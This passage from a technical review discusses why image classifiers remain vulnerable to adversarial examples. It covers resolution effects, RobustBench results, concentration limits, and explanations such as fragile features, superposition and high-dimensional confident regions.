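| VegSeed | mean squared change, millionths | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| VegSeed | ℓ2 distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | mean squared change, millionths | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
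| Food-30 | ℓ2 distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | mean squared change, millionths | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| ResynthDB | ℓ2 distance | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

From the smallest image size to the largest, the mean squared change falls by a factor of 6 to 22, so by this measure adversarial examples become easier to make as resolution rises. The ℓ2 distance, however, grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. If these networks followed the theorem about enlarged digits, the mean squared change would stay constant and the ℓ2 distance would grow by a factor of 6.25.

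Real photographs gain detail at higher resolution, so only half of that theorem applies to them. A classifier for 256-by-256 pictures can average blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a classifier for 64-by-64 pictures. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combination withstands at least as large a change as the small classifier does. By this measure, the best possible robustness cannot fall as resolution rises, so the decline in the table must come from the networks and their training. On Food-30, the combination should withstand a mean squared change of about 315 millionths, more than three times what the best 256-by-256 network could. This assumes that averaged pictures resemble the 64-by-64 versions, which the researchers made by interpolation. The combination would also have the small network's accuracy on unaltered images, which is typically lower.

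Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. They extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks on classifiers that assign at least a fixed share V of the cube to every label. For these classifiers, an extra ℓ2 distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π) is enough, which is 1.5 for V = 1/1000 at any resolution. Like the original theorem, the extension needs a bounded U, so it gives no guarantee for photographs. In the experiments, targeted attacks needed 1.5 to 2 times the ℓ2 distance of untargeted ones, averaged over the target classes.

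### Why networks get worse as images grow

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, traced the effect of resolution to the way networks start out. They object that image data violate the assumptions of the geometric theorems, and that more detail should make classification easier. Consider a single unit connected to all d input values. Standard practice sets its starting weights to random numbers of typical size 1/√d, which keeps its output at a moderate level. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every value by ε, each in the direction that raises the output, changes the output by about

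ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation would mostly cancel out. Vulnerability provably grows like √d at the start of training for most common feedforward designs, whatever the arrangement of layers. For an ℓ2 attacker, this means the distance needed for a given effect doesn't depend on d. In the best networks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, that distance grew somewhat, but by far less than the 6.25-fold that averaging makes possible.

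Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether training removes the problem by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256, copying pixels to fill the larger size. After ordinary training, vulnerability still increased with image size, and the gradients that cause it grew roughly like √d. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on size, and strong enough adversarial training eliminated it. Networks trained at every image size then had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 by 32.

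Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, linked adversarial vulnerability to directions in which the data hardly vary. Training does not teach a network how to respond to changes in those directions, so an attacker can exploit whatever response it happens to have. For two-layer networks, they proved that the ℓ∞ change needed to fool the network in such directions shrinks towards zero as the number of unused dimensions grows. They also added grey borders to MNIST digits. A classifier could ignore the border, which carries no information, so the best possible robustness stays the same. Yet as the border widened, smaller and smaller ℓ2 changes were enough to fool ordinary networks, until the effect levelled off.

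Higher resolution similarly adds unused dimensions. Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of directions in which images vary locally) of ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches. One method gave 29 at 64 by 64 pixels and 31 at 320 by 320, although the number of values per image rose from 12,288 to 307,200. Ordinary networks reached 99% accuracy at each size but were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks at larger sizes.

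The number of inputs to the network doesn't fully explain the effect of resolution. One of the designs that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested resizes every picture to 224 by 224 before it reaches the network. Without any defence, the mean squared change needed to fool it on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 between the smallest and largest pictures, probably because an attacker can use fine patterns in a larger picture that a small one can't hold. The trend doesn't hold at every size. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) describes experiments with resized MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images in which robustness generally fell as images grew, but was also worse at very small sizes against most attacks.

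It is unclear how much of the decline better training could remove for real high-resolution photographs. Adversarial training did not remove it in experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, but they stopped each training attack at the first wrong answer, so their networks learned from weaker examples than attacks with a large fixed budget would provide. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 classes. With adversarial training, networks that used the 256-by-256 pictures combined accuracy and robustness better than networks that used shrunken copies. However, the attacks in their resolution experiments were very weak, changing each pixel value by about 0.08% of its range, compared with 3% for the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

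## The shortfall of trained classifiers and its possible causes

In April 2026, the top-ranked network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255 correctly labelled 93.68% of unaltered test images, and 73.71% under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had trained it on 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the ranking in July and found that none of its 98 networks dated from after 2024. It gives the highest robust accuracy as 75.28%, for a version of the same network with an added component, but RobustBench lists that version at 73.10% after a stronger attack.

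The highest published figure seems to be 74.97%, with 95.76% on unaltered images. Wu, Song and colleagues reported it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) for a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Huang, Chen and Lin reached 72.03% and 95.13% with a smaller transformer in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). Both groups trained on 50 million synthetic images, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that very large synthetic datasets can inflate robustness estimates.

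The table compares trained networks with the limits computed for classifiers with similar error rates. The first two rows use the networks of Wu and Huang and their colleagues, and the last uses the most robust network on RobustBench with an error rate near 8%. The limits come from searches for error regions that expand slowly, so the true limits could be higher.

| Error rate assumed | Limit without labels | Limit with labels | Network's error rate | Network's robust accuracy |
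| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 93.7% | 91.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| 5% | 93.7% | 91.0% | 4.9% | 72.0% |
| 8% | about 90% | about 82% | 7.8% | 67.7% |

The best network loses about 21 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Concentration accounts for at most about 1 point of that loss, or about 4 with the condition on uncertain labels. This leaves at least 16 points unexplained, or about 14 at the higher error rate. The gap is smaller for ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Wu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 86.1% with 3% error, while the limit that accounts for uncertain labels is 91.7% for 5% error.

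Robust training also causes some of the ordinary errors. Bunzel compared 96 of the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. The best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of CIFAR-10 test images right. Concentration would place even weaker limits on a robust classifier with so few errors, so the limits in the table do not apply to every possible classifier.

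### A possible plateau near 90%

Part of the shortfall may come from the way researchers score attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study in which people classified attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people get about 90% of attacked images right, and that the other 10% no longer fit their original labels. In one example, the attack changed a picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse".

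The usual perturbation budget is supposed to be too small to change which class a person sees in an image. It may still be large enough to do so for some CIFAR-10 images, which have only 32 by 32 pixels, when the attack targets a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily than images made to attack ordinary ones. The distances between photographs of different classes don't rule this out, because an altered photograph of a horse can look like a deer without being close to any photograph of a deer.

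Benchmarks score answers against the original label, so a classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image would score only about 90%. The limits from concentration use the error-region definition, under which a classifier is right to change its answer when the correct label changes. Up to 10 points of the gap in the table could therefore come from comparing results that use different definitions. The effect is probably smaller, because an attacker who had to preserve the label might often find another change that fools the classifier. The 90% figure also doesn't measure human robust accuracy, since the attacks targeted a network, not the people in the study.

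The same group found a plateau near 90% by a different method. They trained WideResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack to the formula

L = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + F)ʳ/Dᵇ + E(1 + F)ˢ,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and F a standard score for how far the synthetic images differ from real ones (0 is perfect). The other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but the third remains however large both become. Converted to accuracy, the formula levels off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images.

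Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the paper's best network, so each tenfold increase in computation would add less than 2 points of robust accuracy. But the estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude from a single family of networks, and the transformer of Wu and colleagues has since done 1.3 points better than that network with a sixth as many synthetic images. The agreement between the formula and the human study could be a coincidence. Even if both are right, the best network to date is still about 15 points below people.

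### Errors in noise around one image

The first possible explanation for the remainder applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to noisy copies of a single picture. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues made this connection in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value and a classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

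from an error. With σ = 0.1, the classifier would need an error rate below 3 in 10 million to raise this distance to the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It can therefore resist attacks on noisy images only if it makes practically no mistakes on them.

A classifier that seems stable under noise can still be easy to attack. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and looked for the smallest successful attack on every image. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image, with ℓ2 lengths of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack. They did the same for Fashion-MNIST and tested existing networks on ImageNet.

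The last three columns of the table give the share of vulnerable images that the network misclassified under at least one of the random changes. For the first two datasets, the figures are medians over pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Values per image | Vulnerable to attack | Noise up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
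| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

Sutton and colleagues explain this with a flat boundary at distance ε from an image. Random noise of length 10ε in 3,072 dimensions typically moves the image towards the boundary by only 10ε/55, or 0.18ε, because nearly all the noise points in other directions. Such noise would cross the boundary only about once in 70 million tries. They prove that this probability shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

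Real boundaries are not flat over such distances. If they were, 2,000 random changes would almost never produce an error on CIFAR-10, but they did for 40.6% of the vulnerable images. Still, the experiment shows that passing a noise test proves little about a classifier's robustness to adversarial examples.

The two results are consistent. Frequent errors in noise imply that adversarial examples are close, but adversarial examples can also be close when errors in noise are too rare to observe. In the flat-boundary example, putting an error rate of one in 70 million into the formula above gives back the distance ε.

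When Sutton and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with large added noise, accuracy fell sharply and vulnerability hardly changed. Errors on noisy images also explain only part of the shortfall, because the inequality doesn't explain why a network misclassifies noisy pictures that people recognise, and it sets no limit on a network that makes no such errors.

### Random weights

Isoperimetry can also apply to the weights of a network. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, studied networks before training, when their weights are still random. In many standard designs, the distribution of the first layer's weights doesn't change under rotation. Here a rotation changes the direction of the input as a list of numbers; it does not turn the picture. For a network that connects every input value to every unit of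 the first layer, and whose output changes sign whenever the input does, the argument is as follows:

1. Rotating the input has the same effect on the output as rotating the first layer's weights the opposite way.
2. Take all the inputs that rotations can produce from one image. The network's output is zero or positive on at least half of them and zero or negative on at least half, because each input has an opposite.
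3. By the isoperimetric inequality for rotations, nearly all of these inputs are close to one where the output has the other sign.
4. Since the weights are random and have no preferred direction, the original image is no different from a randomly chosen input of this kind. It therefore very probably has such a neighbour too.

For an image with d input values, some perturbation no larger than τ/√(d − 2) times the image's ℓ2 norm changes the sign of the output, with probability at least 1 − 2 · exp(−τ²/32). For a CIFAR-10-sized image, this means that a perturbation of at most 12% of the norm is enough with probability at least one half. That is an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5, seven times the usual perturbation budget.

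The theorem also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at each position in an image. For these layers, d is the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has only 3 values per pixel, so the bound gives no useful information there. A second theorem, for the more common ReLU networks (which set negative values to zero), also requires many values at each position.

These theorems assume nothing about how images are distributed, so they would hold even if photographs were not concentrated. However, they apply to networks with random weights, and training changes the weights. Random weights may help explain why ordinary training starts from a vulnerable network and often leaves it vulnerable. They explain much less about the shortfall that remains after adversarial training has raised robust accuracy from about zero to 75%. Daniely mentions related results for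 trained two-layer networks, but the best image classifiers are far deeper.

### Too little data or computation

A robust classifier may exist but require more training examples to learn than researchers have. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that this can happen with Gaussian data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that the number of examples needed for robust learning grows like √d, where d is the dimension of the data.

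A simple calculation shows where √d comes from. Suppose two classes have centres at θ and −θ, where every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. Each coordinate of an example varies around its class centre with standard deviation s, a small multiple of the fourth root of d. A learner reverses the sign of all examples from the second class, averages n examples to get a vector w, and classifies a new point x by the sign of w · x. Each coordinate of w then differs from the matching coordinate of θ by about s/√n.

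Without an attacker, one example can be enough, because the errors in the many coordinates mostly cancel. But an ℓ∞ attacker can move every coordinate by ε against the sign of w, so the errors add up. If the errors are large, the attack lowers the score by about εds/√n, while a typical score is about d. To withstand this, the learner needs n to be at least of order ε²s², which grows like √d.

Experiments confirm that more training images help a great deal. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer for the same number of steps on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Against a somewhat weaker attack than usual, its robust accuracy was 56.9% with only the real CIFAR-10 training images, 73.6% with only synthetic ones and 73.8% when nine-tenths were synthetic. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

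The synthetic images came from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10. The original 50,000 training images, together with the generator's built-in assumptions about images, must therefore contain enough information for a robust accuracy above 70%. The transformer reached only 57% because it could not extract that information directly from the real images, not because of a strict shortage of real data. Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason synthetic data help, and cite evidence that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones.

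The obstacle could also be computation. Daniely cites work by Bubeck and colleagues on constructed learning tasks for which robust training is computationally harder than ordinary training, but it is unknown whether this is also true of classifying photographs. More computation helps in practice. When Wu and colleagues trained their larger transformer for five times as long, its robust accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.0%. But the computation needed for each further point seems to rise so quickly that better methods look more promising than larger versions of the current ones.

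### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks learn patterns that predict the label but that people can't see and an attacker can easily change. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't steer a network away from such patterns. To test this, the researchers altered training images slightly so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, and then labelled them with that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, but a new network trained on them classified unaltered photographs with accuracy well above chance.

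The experiment is strong evidence that some adversarial changes carry real information about the classes. This would also explain the lower accuracy Bunzel found in robust networks, which cannot use some useful patterns. But the gap in accuracy has been shrinking, and the best robust transformer now classifies nearly 96% of unaltered images correctly.

Fragile features explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable better than they explain why robust networks remain so. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on these features, so it isn't clear why it should succeed on three-quarters of images and fail on the rest. Salvatore and colleagues object that the explanation doesn't account for a broader change they observed in robust networks, one that affects all the inputs a network confidently assigns to a class.

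### Overlapping features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles to one another, so activating one also slightly activates others. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

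Suppose that a target feature overlaps with 50 others, each by 0.1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε spreads it equally over those 50 features, changing each by ε/√50, or 0.14ε. Each change adds only 0.014ε to the target, but together they add 0.71ε. Without changing the target directly, the attack has 71% of the effect of using the whole budget on it.

Gorton and Lewis found that superposition and adversarial vulnerability affected each other in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice as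 much interference between features as robust ones.

The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can measure superposition in them directly without knowing the true features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was more accurate for ResNet18 networks that had been trained against larger attacks. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet transformers, where methods that improved robustness also made reconstruction easier.

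Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the improvement, but activity that varies in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap. Huang and colleagues found that adding synthetic images to adversarial training reduced the number of directions a CIFAR-10 network needed for accurate classification from 14 to 11. When they combined synthetic images with their other method, which trains a classifier to match the internal activity of an image generator, the number rose to 15. Fewer directions therefore can't be the whole explanation, although they counted directions on CIFAR-10 and measured reconstruction on ImageNet. Neither group could change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

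### Regions that a network accepts with confidence

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. They hypothesize that this set has far more dimensions than the set of photographs people would assign to the class. If it fills most of the image space, every picture is close to the set for some wrong class. They call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

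To sample the set, they started from images of random noise and changed them step by step until the network was confident. They then measured the dimension with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)²/Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances along the principal components. The ratio is k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in others. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. The low figure for photographs reflects the same property that keeps their concentration low under ℓ2 distance, namely that they vary mostly in a few directions.

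Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, down to about 250. Most samples looked like noise, but in one network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios (80 to 140) looked like a horse, a dog and a deer. The researchers conclude that networks can't become fully robust until these sets are as low-dimensional as the corresponding human ones.

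The measurements do not establish that dimension is the cause. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so every input in the set is surrounded by a small ball of inputs also in the set. Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions whether or not the network is robust. The set of images a person would call a cat also has full dimension, since faint noise doesn't make a cat unrecognisable. Salvatore and colleagues compare all inputs that a network accepts with a sample of photographs, not with all inputs that people would accept.

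The samples start from random noise, which varies equally in all directions and has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a small change makes a network confident, the samples stay close to the noise and keep a ratio near 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which can give the samples more structure. Some of the correlation between dimension and robustness could therefore come from the sampling method. A better test would start from many kinds of image, or lower the dimension directly and measure whether robustness improved.

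Salvatore and colleagues also calculated distances for a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid. A random image has a squared distance of about 500 from a low-dimensional ellipsoid but only about 50 from one with all 3,072 dimensions, which supports the idea that high-dimensional sets are closer. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and an ℓ∞ attack with the usual budget can move an image by at most 1.74 in ℓ2 distance, so the simplified case does not explain why attacks succeed with such small changes.

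### Which explanations can be true together

All of these explanations are compatible with the low measured concentration of image data. The noise explanation uses Gaussian noise that an experimenter adds, and the theorems about random weights don't involve a data distribution. The others concern what a network learns. If photographs allow a robust classifier, training could still fail to find it for any of these reasons.

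Several of these causes could operate at once. A network may start out vulnerable because of its random weights, and then learn fragile features that overlap inside it. Adversarial training might only partly correct both problems because it has too few examples or too little computation. Errors in noise and large regions of confident classification would then follow from these causes and need no separate explanation.

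The fragile-feature and superposition explanations conflict most strongly. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain the experiment with mislabelled images, because an attack activates parts of the network that are useful for recognising the wrong class. But a network with enough room to store every feature separately should be much more robust if overlap between features is the main cause, whereas it would still learn the fragile patterns if they are in the photographs themselves. Making networks larger doesn't settle this, because a larger network may use the extra room to store more features.

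A shortage of data can't be the only cause either. It could explain the gap Yang and colleagues found between performance on training and test images, but Dai and colleagues' networks failed even on their training images at a much larger ℓ2 budget. More examples would not fix that failure, so it must come from the networks or the way they learn.
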